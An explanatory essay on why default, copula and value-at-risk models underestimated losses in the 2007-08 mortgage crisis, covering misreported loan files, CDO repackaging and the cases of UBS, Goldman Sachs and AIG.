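Hard information about a borrower, such as a credit score, fits in a data file. Soft information, which a loan officer learns by talking to the borrower or asking how stable a job is, usually stays out of the file. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) argued in *The failure of models that predict failure* that lenders who sold their loans had little reason to gather soft information, because buyers paid only for what they could see in the file.

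An invented example shows how this defeats a model. Suppose that borrowers with a certain credit score are of two kinds. Those with secure jobs default 5% of the time and those with insecure jobs 15% of the time. A lender that keeps its loans asks about jobs and turns the second kind away, so the records show a default rate of 5% for that score. The lender then begins to sell its loans and stops asking. If half its new borrowers have insecure jobs, the default rate becomes 10%, but a model fitted to the old records still predicts 5%. In symbols,

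*P*(default | *x*) = Σ *P*(default | *x*, *s*) × *P*(*s* | *x*)

where *x* is the hard information, *s* is the soft information, and the sum runs over all values of *s*. The risk of each kind of borrower has stayed the same, but the mix *P*(*s* | *x*) has changed. A million more loans from the earlier period would only make the modeller more certain of the wrong number.

Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who in 1976 criticised the use of statistical models to predict the effects of government policy. He argued that people adapt to the rules and incentives they face, so a relationship observed under one policy may disappear when the policy changes. In the mortgage market, using the models changed lenders' incentives. Once investors and agencies judged loans by a fixed list of recorded features, lenders gained by making loans that looked good on that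 list, whatever else they knew or could have found out.

Rajan and colleagues looked for signs of this in subprime loans made between 1997 and 2006 and sold into securities. A lender that has gathered soft information will charge a doubtful borrower more, so the interest rate should help to predict default. As securitisation grew, the interest rate became a worse predictor. They also fitted a default model to a period when lenders sold fewer of their loans, then applied it to a period when lenders sold more. The model underestimated defaults in the second period, most clearly among borrowers for whom soft information was more valuable.

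That pattern is good evidence for their explanation, since falling house prices alone would not obviously produce it. But securitisation grew while the market was also changing in other ways, and the researchers presented lenders' incentives as only one cause of the models' failure. Mortgage default models have also failed when private securitisation barely existed.

Demyanyk and Van Hemert (2007), in *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, measured the same change by how each year's loans performed, using a database that covered roughly half of the subprime market. After adjusting for differences in borrowers, loan terms and economic conditions, including house prices, they found that loan quality had declined for six years in a row before the crisis. Rising house prices hid the decline between 2003 and 2005, because borrowers who could not pay were able to sell or refinance. They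 concluded that the problem could have been detected with this adjustment long before the crisis, and that the firms packaging the loans were to some extent aware of it.

The defaults that remain after such an adjustment are those the model does not explain, and bad lending is only one possible explanation. Gerardi and colleagues pointed out that a model that understates the effect of falling prices would leave the same defaults unexplained, and that no research at the time had distinguished between the two explanations. Their national model had predicted too many defaults for loans from 2004, which is hard to reconcile with a steady decline in loan quality, although their Massachusetts models had predicted too few for the same year.

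The mix of borrowers can also change even if lenders change nothing. National Mortgage Professional's *The U.S. Mortgage Crisis* describes "macroeconomic adverse selection", an idea developed by Joseph Breeden, who builds credit-risk models. Careful people borrow when interest rates and house prices are low, and wait when both are rising. Those who still apply while they are rising tend to need the money urgently, understand the terms poorly or be betting that prices will rise further. In data going back to 1990, the article finds that mortgage borrowers shifted from good to poor risks in 1994, 1999 and 2003. In each of those years, interest rates began to rise after falling, and house prices began to climb quickly.

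This would explain how borrowers could become riskier while their average credit score rose, since a score records past payments and not the reason for borrowing. But three turning points are too few to support a firm conclusion, and by 2003 lenders were changing their behaviour too. The article's evidence can't show how much of that year's turn came from the applicants and how much from the lenders who accepted them.

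### False entries in the loan files

A model can also fail because its inputs are false. The rating agencies did not check loan files against outside records, but economists did after the crisis, focusing on two entries. One was whether the borrower would live in the house, since landlords and speculators can default without losing their own homes. The other was whether the borrower had a second loan on the same house, which leaves less of the owner's money at stake.

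Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, compared what sellers had told investors about each mortgage with a credit bureau's records of the same borrower. The data set contained 1.9 million loans made between 2005 and 2007, according to SLCG Economic Consulting's *Misrepresentation of Asset Quality in RMBS*. In an earlier version, Piskorski and colleagues (2013) found that about one loan in ten had a false entry for occupancy or second loans. In the published version, 7–14% of loans had false information about the borrower's stake in the house. Loans with a false entry defaulted 70% more often than similar loans without one.

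Not all the falsehoods came from borrowers. Piskorski and colleagues concluded that many probably arose late in the chain between lender and investor, and they found some in the securities of every reputable firm they examined. Griffin and Maturana (2016) found in *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?* that in two-thirds of the cases with an unreported second loan, the same lender had made both loans, so it must have had the correct information in its records.

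Griffin and Maturana found a much higher total, with about 48% of the loans they studied showing at least one sign of misreporting. Those loans were 51% more likely to fall behind. The total was higher probably mainly because they added a third sign, an inflated valuation of the house. A valuation is an opinion, so it is harder to call false than an unreported loan is. Still, Kruger and Maturana (2021), in *Collateral misreporting in the residential mortgage-backed security market*, found that 45% of valuations for purchases matched the agreed price exactly and almost none came in below it. The valuations were on average 5% higher than computer estimates for the same houses. Many valuers evidently started from the price the lender needed.

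For second loans alone, the studies agree fairly well. In *Misreporting of Second Liens in Portfolio Mortgages and Privately Securitized Mortgages*, Yavas and Zhu found that more than 33% of securitised mortgages and more than 27% of those that banks had kept had a second loan behind them. Over 40% of these second loans did not appear in the main mortgage's file. If that rate applied equally to both groups, about 13% of securitised mortgages had a hidden second loan, which is within the range that Piskorski and colleagues reported. Banks also kept mortgages with hidden second loans, which suggests that some of the misreporting was carelessness, or that borrowers had deceived the banks too.

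Some of this was visible without credit bureau data. In the LoanPerformance data, loans for exactly 80% of a house's value defaulted more often than loans for slightly more or slightly less. Gerardi and colleagues think that many of these borrowers had taken out a second loan that was missing from the data. The actuaries Louise Francis and Virginia Prevosto argued in *Data and Disaster* (2010) that fairly simple statistical checks on data the industry already had could have exposed problems with the mortgages. One such check, a plot of default rates against loan size as a share of the house's value, would have revealed the odd result at 80%, though an analyst would still have had to ask why it was there.

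False entries in loan files probably had a moderate direct effect on the size of the losses. If 10% of loans have a false entry and default 70% more often, the pool's default rate rises by 7% (10% × 70%), for example from 20 defaults per 100 loans to 21.4. With Griffin and Maturana's figures, it rises by about 24% (48% × 51%), to almost 25 defaults. Both results assume that the false entries account for all of the extra risk. They may overstate the models' error, because older loan files probably contained some false entries too, and a model fitted to those files would already reflect their effect. They may also understate it, because neither study covers invented incomes.

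Researchers also disagree about whether the truth would have mattered to buyers. Piskorski and colleagues found no sign that bond prices at the time of sale reflected the false entries, and Kruger and Maturana found the same for inflated valuations. One explanation is that investors did not know. The Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013), a response to the first of these studies, argued instead that any deception had little or no effect on investors' decisions and was unlikely to have played a significant role in the crisis. Investors knowingly bought large numbers of loans without proof of income, and people who expect house prices to keep rising may not care much about a second loan. The Atlanta Fed, one of the regional banks of the Federal Reserve, also employed Gerardi, so its view is not independent of the argument that house prices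 were the main cause.

### How much each explanation accounts for

Lehman's table allows a rough estimate of how much of the error came from house-price forecasts. The analysts' average expected loss was at most 7.3%, and the eventual loss was about 22%. If they had been certain of the meltdown scenario, they would have forecast 17.1%, which closes about two-thirds of the gap. If their average was as low as 3.3%, the share is nearly three-quarters. It may be higher still, because prices fell further than in the scenario. But this is one report by one bank, and house prices explain less of the error in other models. The better Massachusetts model, supplied with the correct prices, still missed 37% of the foreclosures among 2005 buyers, and the national model missed most of the increase between 2004 and 2005.

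Comparisons between years also suggest that prices mattered more than the recorded quality of loans. Gerardi and colleagues found that the average loan from 2006 defaulted more often than even the riskiest type of loan from 2004. Foote and colleagues showed that default rates rose at about the same time for borrowers with poor credit scores, no down payment, or incomplete proof of income. They also found that 84% of the borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010 had the same monthly payment when they first fell behind as when they took out the loan. This ruled out the popular explanation that loans became unaffordable when low introductory interest rates expired.

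Changed lending and borrowing probably explain much of the rest of the underestimate, and false entries a smaller part, but no exact division is possible because the faults made one another worse. For example, a buyer might pay $200,000 for a house with a reported loan of $160,000 and a hidden second loan of $40,000. If prices rise by 14%, the owner can sell for $228,000 and repay both lenders, so the false entry does no harm. If prices fall by 14%, the house is worth $172,000. The loan file then shows $12,000 of equity, but the owner actually owes $28,000 more than the house is worth, and losing a job is likely to lead to default.

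## Why did repackaging mortgage bonds multiply the error?

The AAA ratings of CDOs built from BBB mortgage bonds depended on default correlation, which is how strongly borrowers or bonds tend to default together.

The statistician Nate Silver gives an example in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*. A pool holds five loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and a tranche loses money only if all five default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 0.05⁵, or 1 in 3.2 million. If the loans always default together, the chance is 1 in 20, which is 160,000 times as high even though the risk of each loan is the same.

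### The Gaussian copula

Real loans fall somewhere between these extremes. The usual tool for placing them was the Gaussian copula, a formula that joins separate default probabilities into one joint distribution by means of a correlation number, ρ. In its simplest version, each loan has a score

*X* = √ρ · *M* + √(1−ρ) · *ε*

where *M* is a factor that all the loans share, such as the state of the economy or the level of house prices, and *ε* is the borrower's own luck. Both are independent draws from the standard bell curve, so *X* follows the same curve, and the scores of any two loans have a correlation of ρ. A loan defaults when *X* falls below Φ⁻¹(*p*), where *p* is its default probability, Φ(*z*) is the chance that a draw from the bell curve is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. For *p* = 5%, the threshold is −1.645.

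Now suppose *M* is known. The loan defaults if √ρ · *M* + √(1−ρ) · *ε* is below Φ⁻¹(*p*), which means that *ε* must be below (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √ρ · *M*) / √(1−ρ). The chance of that is

*p*(*M*) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √ρ · *M*) / √(1−ρ) )

Once *M* is fixed, the only remaining randomness is each borrower's own luck, which averages out in a large pool. So *p*(*M*) is also roughly the share of the pool that defaults.

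When *M* = −2.33, the economy is in a state so bad that only 1% of states are worse. With ρ at 20%, the fraction in the formula is (−1.645 + 0.447 × 2.33) / 0.894, or about −0.67, and Φ(−0.67) is 25%, so a quarter of the loans default. The table compares three values of ρ for loans with the same 5% default probability.

| ρ | Share in default when *M* = 0 | Share in default when *M* = −2.33 | Chance that more than half default |
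|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | 12% | practically zero |
| 20% | 3.3% | 25% | about 1 in 8,500 |
| 40% | 1.7% | 41% | about 1 in 215 |

The senior tranche in the earlier example starts to lose money at 50 defaults per 100 loans, so the last column gives its risk of loss. That risk rises about fortyfold when ρ goes from 20% to 40%, even though the expected number of defaults doesn't change.

A high correlation also means fewer defaults in ordinary years. When *M* is at its middle value, zero, only 1.7% of the loans default at a ρ of 40%, compared with 4.6% at a ρ of 5%. A modeller who has seen only ordinary years could easily take the low default rate as a sign that the loans are safe.

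### Using junior tranches as raw material

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, start with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default. If the defaults are independent, a senior tranche that loses only when both bonds default has a 1% chance of loss, and a junior tranche that loses when either defaults has a 19% chance. They then pool that junior tranche with one from another pair of bonds and divide the pool in the same way. The new senior tranche loses only if both junior tranches do, a chance of 0.19², or 3.6%, so it is safer than the original bonds even though it is made from two of the riskiest pieces.

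CDOs repackaged mortgage bonds on a large scale. According to Moody's figures that Coval and colleagues cite, the share of CDOs that held other securitised debt rose from 2.6% by value in 1998 to 55% in 2006. One example in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report is Kleros Real Estate Funding III, a CDO that UBS arranged. At least half of its tranches below AAA went into other CDOs.

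Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds to see how errors pass through such a structure. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and lost half its value if it did. In every pool, a junior tranche absorbed losses up to 6% of the pool's value, a middle tranche absorbed the next 6%, and a senior tranche absorbed the rest. The senior tranches earned AAA ratings, and the middle tranches earned the lowest investment grade. The researchers then pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided that pool at the same points, and the new middle tranche also earned AAA.

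They then changed the assumptions and graded the tranches again. Their starting values were a default probability of 5% and a correlation of 20%.

| New assumption | Senior tranche of an original pool | Middle tranche after repackaging | Senior tranche after repackaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default probability of 7.5% | AAA | BBB range | AAA |
| Default probability of 10% | A range | below the scale | AAA |
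| Default probability of 12.5% | BBB range | below the scale | B range |
| Correlation of 40% | A range | B range | AAA |
| Correlation of 60% | BBB range | C | AAA |

When the default probability doubled to 10%, the original senior tranche lost 0.01% of its expected payoff and the original middle tranche lost 8%. The repackaged middle tranche, which had been rated AAA, lost half. It was backed by original middle tranches, and their 8% loss was more than the new junior tranche could absorb, since that tranche covered only the first 6%. The remainder fell on the repackaged middle tranche, which covered only the next 6%, so a couple of percentage points were a large share of it. The repackaged senior tranche kept its AAA rating at a default probability of 10% but was far below investment grade at 12.5%.

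The simulation probably understates the danger. Coval and colleagues assumed that defaults in different pools were unrelated, but mortgage pools all depended on American house prices. The correlation they used also appears to be very mild. Their figure of 20% seems to be √ρ, the weight on the common factor, rather than ρ itself, because the copula formula reproduces their starting results at a ρ of about 4%.

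The middle tranche from the earlier example starts to lose money once more than 12.5% of its loans default. With *p* at 5% and ρ at 20%, that happens whenever *M* is below −1.38, which is about 8% of the time. If fifty large pools share the same *M*, all fifty middle tranches start to lose money together. The chance that at least half of them lose money is therefore also about 8%, but someone who treated them as independent bonds with an 8% risk each would put it at less than one in a trillion.

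Pooling thousands of loans averages out the borrowers' individual luck and leaves the risk they share. Tranches from different pools can therefore be almost perfectly correlated even if the loans are only weakly correlated. Actual pools did not share exactly the same *M*, since they held loans from different places and years, but Coval and colleagues point out that those places and years overlapped a good deal.

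Earlier CDOs were meant to be diverse. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes "multisector" CDOs that mixed mortgages with mobile home loans, aircraft leases and mutual fund fees. Several of those sectors did badly in the early 2000s, and many in the industry blamed the variety, reasoning that no manager could be an expert in every sector. They turned to subprime and similar mortgages, which had a good record and which they thought they understood. CDOs became less diverse as a result, although their AAA ratings still depended on diversification.

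The grades also didn't show when the losses would come. A company can default on its bonds in a good year because it is badly run, but a senior CDO tranche fails almost only when *M* is very low, which is when its holders are likely to be losing money on everything else too. Coval and colleagues compare buying such a tranche to selling insurance against a collapse of the whole economy. They argue that investors should have demanded much more interest for it than for a company bond of the same grade, and that those who relied on the grade alone were paid too little.

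### Where the correlation numbers came from

The first formula of this kind in finance was based on very little data. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*, trace it to Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist in California who developed it between 1987 and 1991. Vasicek wanted to help banks swap loans with one another, so he had to estimate how often borrowers would default together. With almost no direct evidence of this, he chose the bell curve because it was the standard and most familiar option. In 1997 the bank J.P. Morgan released CreditMetrics, a program that used the same structure and simulated thousands of scenarios.

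David X. Li, a statistician who had taught actuarial science, extended the method around 2000. Vasicek's version covered only whether a company would default within a fixed period, and Li wanted to know when. A former teaching colleague had been working on annuities for married couples, where one spouse's death raises the other's risk of dying. The colleague's team joined the spouses' life expectancies with a copula, and Li used the same method to join companies' times to default.

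Li could estimate when each company was likely to default from the yield on its bonds or the price of insurance against its default, instead of from records of past defaults. This gave him plentiful, current data even though defaults are rare. But prices reflect what traders believe and how much they want to be paid for risk. MacKenzie and Spears compare this to a bookmaker calculating odds from the bets on each horse without knowing which horse is fastest.

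Banks could not get ρ directly from bond yields, so they first estimated it from how closely companies' share prices moved together, a substitute that a 2005 textbook said had no theoretical justification. In 2003 and 2004, they set up a market in standard tranches tied to the debts of large groups of companies, including one group of 125. Modellers could then run the formula backwards to find the ρ that matched a tranche's market price. But all of this evidence was about companies, not mortgage bonds.

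The rating agencies used a different method, which mattered more for mortgage CDOs. According to staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's ran a Gaussian copula simulation when it knew which bonds a CDO would hold. If the CDO's manager was still buying bonds, Moody's modelled the holdings as a set of identical bonds with one default probability and one correlation assumption. It based each mortgage bond's default probability on the bond's existing Moody's rating. If the mortgage analysts had been too optimistic about the mortgages behind a bond, the CDO model therefore used a default probability that was too low.

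The staff report says that the agencies based their correlations on "a mix of assumptions and historical data". MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *'A device for being able to book P&L'*, found that the mix was mostly judgement. When Standard & Poor's introduced its program CDO Evaluator in November 2001, it set the correlation between two bonds from the same sector, such as two subprime mortgage bonds, at 0.3, the same number it used for two companies in the same industry. But a company's risk depends partly on its own managers, products and debts, whereas with a tranche of a large mortgage pool, little of the risk is specific to the tranche.

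The copula formula gives a rough idea of how much this choice mattered. In the staff report's typical CDO of BBB mortgage bonds, the AAA layer was 76% of the total, so the layers below it could absorb losses of up to 24% of the total. If each failed bond loses half its value, the AAA layer loses money when more than 48% of the bonds fail. Based on the Fitch company default records that Coval and colleagues report, a BBB bond has about a 1.9% chance of defaulting over five years.

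| ρ between the mortgage bonds | Chance that the AAA layer loses money within five years |
|---|---|
| 30% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 90% | about 1 in 67 |

A risk of 1 in 10,000 is low enough for AAA by Fitch's records, and 1 in 67 is typical of a BBB bond. At a correlation (ρ) of 90%, repackaging would have achieved almost nothing.

The agencies had little data from which to better estimate how often mortgage bonds default together. Only 3% of the CDOs issued between 1997 and 1999 held securities like mortgage bonds, so CDOs of this kind had almost no track record. Subprime mortgage bonds dated only from the 1990s, and the one recession since then had been mild. Measuring how often such bonds default together requires data from a period in which many of them default. *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing* (Luo, Tang and Wang, 2009) used simulations to study this problem and attributed part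 of the mispricing of CDOs to the short history of their collateral and part to badly specified models.

Standard & Poor's therefore had hundreds of thousands of loan histories behind its mortgage model, but almost no data behind the number that most affected its CDO ratings. The CDO models needed very little information, and their users filled in what was missing by analogy. This is hard to reconcile with Cukier's description of models that needed enormous amounts of information.

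### Predicted and actual defaults

In a famous comparison, Silver wrote that Standard & Poor's had told investors that an AAA-rated CDO had a 0.12% chance of failing to pay within five years, but that about 28% of them defaulted, more than 230 times the predicted rate. The prediction is in line with ordinary AAA standards, since Fitch's records for companies imply a default rate of about 0.1% over five years. The 28% figure is harder to interpret because other counts are very different.

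Commission staff looked at securities that Moody's had rated in 2006 and counted those that had failed to make a promised payment of principal.

| Securities from 2006 | Rated Aaa, Moody's AAA | Rated Baa, Moody's BBB |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage-backed securities | just under 10% impaired | over 80% impaired |
| CDOs of mortgage and similar bonds | 80% impaired | over 90% impaired |

Top-rated CDO tranches failed about eight times as often as top-rated mortgage bonds, even though both depended largely on the same sort of lending. This is the best direct evidence that repackaging multiplied the error. The count treats any missed principal as a failure, so some of these tranches may have lost only a little. It also covers one of the worst years, while Silver's lower figure presumably includes CDOs from better years or with safer contents.

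The consultancy Fideres gives a much larger ratio, with AAA-rated CDOs of this kind from 2006 defaulting 5,000 times as often as Standard & Poor's had predicted. A default rate can't exceed 100%, so the predicted rate must have been 0.02% or less. Fitch's figure for AAA bonds over a single year is also 0.02%, and much of the ratio's size may come from using a shorter period or a different benchmark. A small change in such a low prediction would change the ratio greatly, so the 80% figure is more useful than the 5,000.

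In *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown*, Barnett-Hart (2009) estimated that CDOs had caused $542 billion in write-downs at financial institutions.

A single crisis can't show whether the correlation or the default probability was wrong, because raising either one makes mass defaults far more likely. If a BBB mortgage bond had a 1.9% chance of default and ρ was 30%, the failure of 80% of these bonds would require an *M* of about −5.1, which has a chance of roughly one in five million. Raising ρ to 90% makes the chance one in 150. Leaving ρ at 30% and raising the default probability to 20% makes it about one in 400. Both errors probably had the same origin, because falling house prices made each bond more likely to fail and made the bonds fail together.

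### Did the formula kill Wall Street?

The best-known account of the CDO disaster blames Li's formula. In the Wired article *Recipe for Disaster*, subtitled "The Formula that Killed Wall Street", Salmon (2009) called the formula instrumental in causing the losses that brought down the world's financial system. He wrote that people largely ignored warnings about its limits because it had become so entrenched and was making them so much money.

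MacKenzie and Spears, two sociologists at Edinburgh, tested that story against 114 interviews with people in the business, 29 of them modellers. They interviewed eight of the modellers before the crisis, and five of those gave an opinion of the formula. Four disliked it, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth, the most junior, defended it as convenient but admitted it tended to underestimate extreme events.

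The modellers complained mainly that the formula did not fit market prices. If it were right, one value of ρ would explain the prices of all the tranches of a given pool. No single value ever did, and the top tranche always needed a higher value than the middle ones. In May 2005, after Standard & Poor's cut the credit ratings of General Motors and Ford to below investment grade, tranche prices moved so far that on some days no value of ρ could reproduce them. Several hedge funds and some banks lost heavily, but the banks kept using the formula.

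Banks used the same model partly because of how they paid their traders. A trader who sold a ten-year deal wanted the bank to count the whole expected profit at once, to raise that year's bonus. Accountants and auditors were more willing to allow this if the trader valued the deal with the model that everyone else used. The bank's risk controllers also used that model to judge whether the trader had properly offset the deal's risks. One modeller explained that using even a much better formula could lose money for years, because the rest of the market would go on setting prices with the old one.

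These are only five opinions, and all of them came after the trouble of 2005, which may have made the speakers more critical of the formula. But they predate the crisis, so hindsight about it can't explain them. They are good evidence that at least some experts used the formula without believing in it. Heavy use of a model is therefore poor evidence that people trusted it, let alone that they trusted it because of its data.

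Most of these modellers worked on CDOs of company debt, which did much less damage. One of them put a bank's losses on these at around a billion dollars, which is painful but survivable. On CDOs of mortgage and similar bonds, Citigroup lost $34 billion, AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion. The Gaussian copula was standard for both kinds of CDO, so it can't by itself explain why only the mortgage kind crippled its holders.

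The people who best understood the formula's faults were mostly not the ones building the securities that failed. Mortgage CDOs often came from other departments, where people did far less modelling of their own. MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed such CDOs which correlation model it had used, and got a blank stare because the firm had none. Anyone planning a deal could download CDO Evaluator and check whether it would get its AAA layer.

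Some CDO builders chose bonds to suit the rating agencies' models. Two interviewees had written programs to find the highest-yielding bonds that would still produce a large enough AAA layer, and a third interviewee's firm sold software that did this. The highest-yielding BBB bonds are usually those that traders consider the riskiest. A CDO filled with them was likely to do worse than a random selection of BBB bonds, but the model assigned each bond the default probability of its grade. The search for yield therefore biased the model's errors toward underestimating defaults, so pooling the bonds couldn't average the errors out.

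Goldman Sachs was a partial exception. It modelled mortgage CDOs using default probabilities and correlations taken from market prices, and it began to leave the subprime market late in 2006. MacKenzie and Spears suspect a connection but could not confirm it, because lawsuits against the bank kept them from interviewing the people involved.

Salmon was right that the AAA ratings relied on a Gaussian copula, but it is unfair to blame Li for them. Standard & Poor's moved to a copula of Li's type only in December 2005, when the boom was nearly over, and Fitch kept its older one-period model. The older versions treated correlation the same way, so the agencies could have given mortgage CDOs the same ratings even if Li had never published. They could also have refused most of those ratings by choosing a much higher ρ in the same formula.

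## Why did the risk measures of banks and supervisors give no warning?

Like the rating agencies, the banks that kept the top layers of CDOs measured the risk of mortgage securities, using their own risk departments. Government supervisors tested the largest mortgage companies. Most banks' figures looked reassuring until the middle of 2007, and the official figures for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still did in early 2008.

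### Value at risk and a decade of calm

After the stock market crash of October 1987, J.P. Morgan's chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, wanted a daily report on how much the bank could lose if the next day was fairly bad (Haldane, 2009, *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*). The bank became an early user of value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If *L* is the loss over one day, the one-day value at risk at 99% is the smallest *v* for which *P*(*L* > *v*) ≤ 1%. A figure of $1 million means that the bank should lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred. From 1997, regulators gave the measure a growing role in their rules.

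The simplest way to calculate value at risk is historical simulation. An analyst works out what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each day of a past period, then ranks the losses. Over 500 trading days, or about two years, the worst 1% is five days, so the value at risk is the sixth-largest loss. The invented figures below are for the same portfolio and two different past periods.

| Rank of loss | Calm period | Period with one bad month |
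|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.9 million | $6.0 million |
| 2 | $0.8 million | $5.0 million |
| 3 | $0.7 million | $4.5 million |
| 4 | $0.6 million | $4.0 million |
| 5 | $0.6 million | $3.5 million |
| 6 (value at risk) | $0.5 million | $3.0 million |

The second figure is six times the first, although the bank owns the same bonds. Recording prices every minute instead of every day would give the analyst far more data, but data from a calm period would still not include a bad month.

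Value at risk also ignores the size of losses beyond the cut-off. If the largest loss in the calm period had been $90 million, value at risk would still be $0.5 million. This is a serious weakness for the top layer of a CDO, which usually loses nothing but very occasionally loses a great deal. If that layer has a 0.5% chance of losing half its value and otherwise loses nothing, its value at risk at 99% is zero, whether the bank owns $1 million of it or $50 billion.

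Haldane thought that banks and supervisors had based their estimates on a very unusual decade. He compared British figures for 1998–2007 with longer records, which begin in 1857 for the first three rows of the table below, in 1954 for house prices and around 1700 for shares. The table gives standard deviations, which measure how far values typically are from their average.

| British series | Standard deviation, 1998–2007 | Standard deviation, long run |
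|---|---|---|
| Annual growth of the economy | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Retail price inflation | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| House price inflation | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| Monthly change in share prices | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The last row is surprising, since share prices varied just as much in the calm decade as over three centuries. But kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, was 3.8 in the calm decade and 62.3 over the three centuries, on a scale where the bell curve scores zero. A modeller who checked only the usual size of price changes would have had no reason to think the decade unusual.

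Haldane calculated value at risk for several large British banks from their share returns, first using data up to July 2007 and then including the crisis. Including the crisis raised the figures by almost 60% on average and more than doubled them for some banks. This suggests that data from calm years made risk look much smaller, although these are not the banks' internal figures. It also suggests that calm data can't be the whole explanation, because a bank that expected losses 60% larger would still have been unprepared for the crisis.

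Haldane called many of the banks' models "data hungry". Better technology had given them vast sets of frequent observations, which let modellers fit the recent past very precisely. This is close to what Cukier described when he made his claim a year later. But Haldane did not name any particular model, and he complained about which years the data came from.

### The CDO tranches that UBS left out of its risk reports

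The Swiss bank UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion between the start of 2007 and the middle of 2008, far more than most of its competitors. Its supervisor ordered it to investigate itself, and in April 2008 the bank published a summary for shareholders. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), based on a separate inquiry, confirmed the bank's account.

The largest losses came from "super senior" tranches, which rank above the other AAA layers of a CDO. UBS owned $50 billion of them just before the crisis. It had bought $20.8 billion of these from other firms, so its holdings were not just tranches it had failed to sell, according to passages of the shareholder report that Salmon reproduced in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*.

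The bank's risk staff relied heavily on the tranches' AAA rating, which fed into their risk measures. They regarded the tranches as "VaR neutral", meaning that buying more would not raise the bank's value at risk, and so left them out of key risk reports. Most business lines also had no ceiling on the face value of these holdings, so no other control forced anyone to notice how large they had become.

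The traders also believed they had insured the biggest group of these tranches, and they treated the positions as fully hedged. But they had bought protection against only the first 2–4% of losses. If a $1 billion position with 3% protection lost 30% of its value, UBS could recover $30 million and would have to bear the other $270 million. By the end of 2007 this group accounted for about 63% of the super senior losses.

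UBS had based the 2–4% on statistical analyses of past price movements. Mortgage CDOs had such a short price history that it was very unlikely to include a housing bust.

The bank's internal research group was more worried. It gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", and from early 2007 it questioned whether models could value subprime securities properly. But these analysts did not expect AAA securities to suffer losses, so even managers who listened to them might have kept the super senior tranches.

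The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken ruinous risks to earn bonuses. The managers kept adding super senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007 and considered asking for higher risk limits, which suggests that they thought the tranches were safe. However, the regulator relied partly on the bank's own inquiry, and people rarely admit to recklessness. As far as the evidence goes, the managers trusted the AAA rating and the bank's reputation for careful risk control, and the amount of data behind either seems to have mattered little.

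In early 2008, UBS removed American mortgage exposures from its daily value-at-risk calculation. *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* quotes the bank's explanation that the measure was not adequate for such illiquid positions.

### Goldman Sachs and the 25-standard-deviation days

In August 2007, GEO, a Goldman Sachs hedge fund that traded shares, was down 27% since the start of the year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, told the Financial Times that Goldman had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

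*How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how long a bank should expect to wait for a loss of 25 standard deviations if daily losses followed the bell curve.

| Daily loss, in standard deviations | Expected once every |
|---|---|
| 2 | 44 trading days |
| 3 | 3 years |
| 4 | 126 years |
| 5 | 14,000 years |
| 7 | 3.1 billion years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

Newspaper commentators had put the last figure at 100,000 years. The universe is only about 14 billion years old, so Goldman had either been extremely unlucky or used the wrong model.

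One objection is that real losses have heavier tails than the bell curve. Dowd and colleagues dismissed it in a footnote, arguing that even a probability 10¹⁰⁰ times as large would make no practical difference. But that depends on how heavy the tails are. Analysts often describe share returns with a curve called Student's *t*. With three degrees of freedom, which makes its tails very heavy, a loss of 25 standard deviations comes about once every 300 years.

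Goldman may also have underestimated the standard deviation. If it used data from calm years and the true value was ten times as large, the moves were 2.5 standard deviations, which even the bell curve produces about once every eight months. Bad days also tend to cluster, which would help explain several in a row.

*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), by the former trader Nassim Taleb, explains what to conclude from such an event. The partners of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, had blamed a "10 sigma" event, sigma being the symbol for a standard deviation. Taleb compares this to measuring a table with a doubtful ruler, where a strange result may reveal more about the ruler than the table. Bayes' rule makes the comparison exact:

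odds after the event = odds before × *P*(event | bell curve) / *P*(event | heavy tails)

Suppose a risk manager initially puts the odds at a million to one that daily losses follow a bell curve rather than the heavy-tailed *t* curve. The probability of a loss of 25 standard deviations on a given day is about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸ under the bell curve and 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ under the *t* curve. After one such loss, the odds are more than 10¹²⁶ to one against the bell curve.

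Viniar's remark is therefore good evidence that Goldman's model of that fund was wrong, but weak evidence about mortgages. People often quote it in accounts of the mortgage crisis, although Goldman had begun to leave the subprime market months earlier.

### AIG's model of defaults

AIG also had a model for its CDO business, but the model left out the risk that ruined the company. Gary Gorton, a finance professor at Yale, designed it for AIG Financial Products, the unit that sold protection on CDO tranches. *How AIG Failed* (Salmon, 2008) quotes press reporting that the model used "mounds of historical data" to estimate the likelihood of default. A former senior executive recalled that Gorton's work helped convince Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit, that selling protection was "free money" because AIG would never have to cover any defaults.

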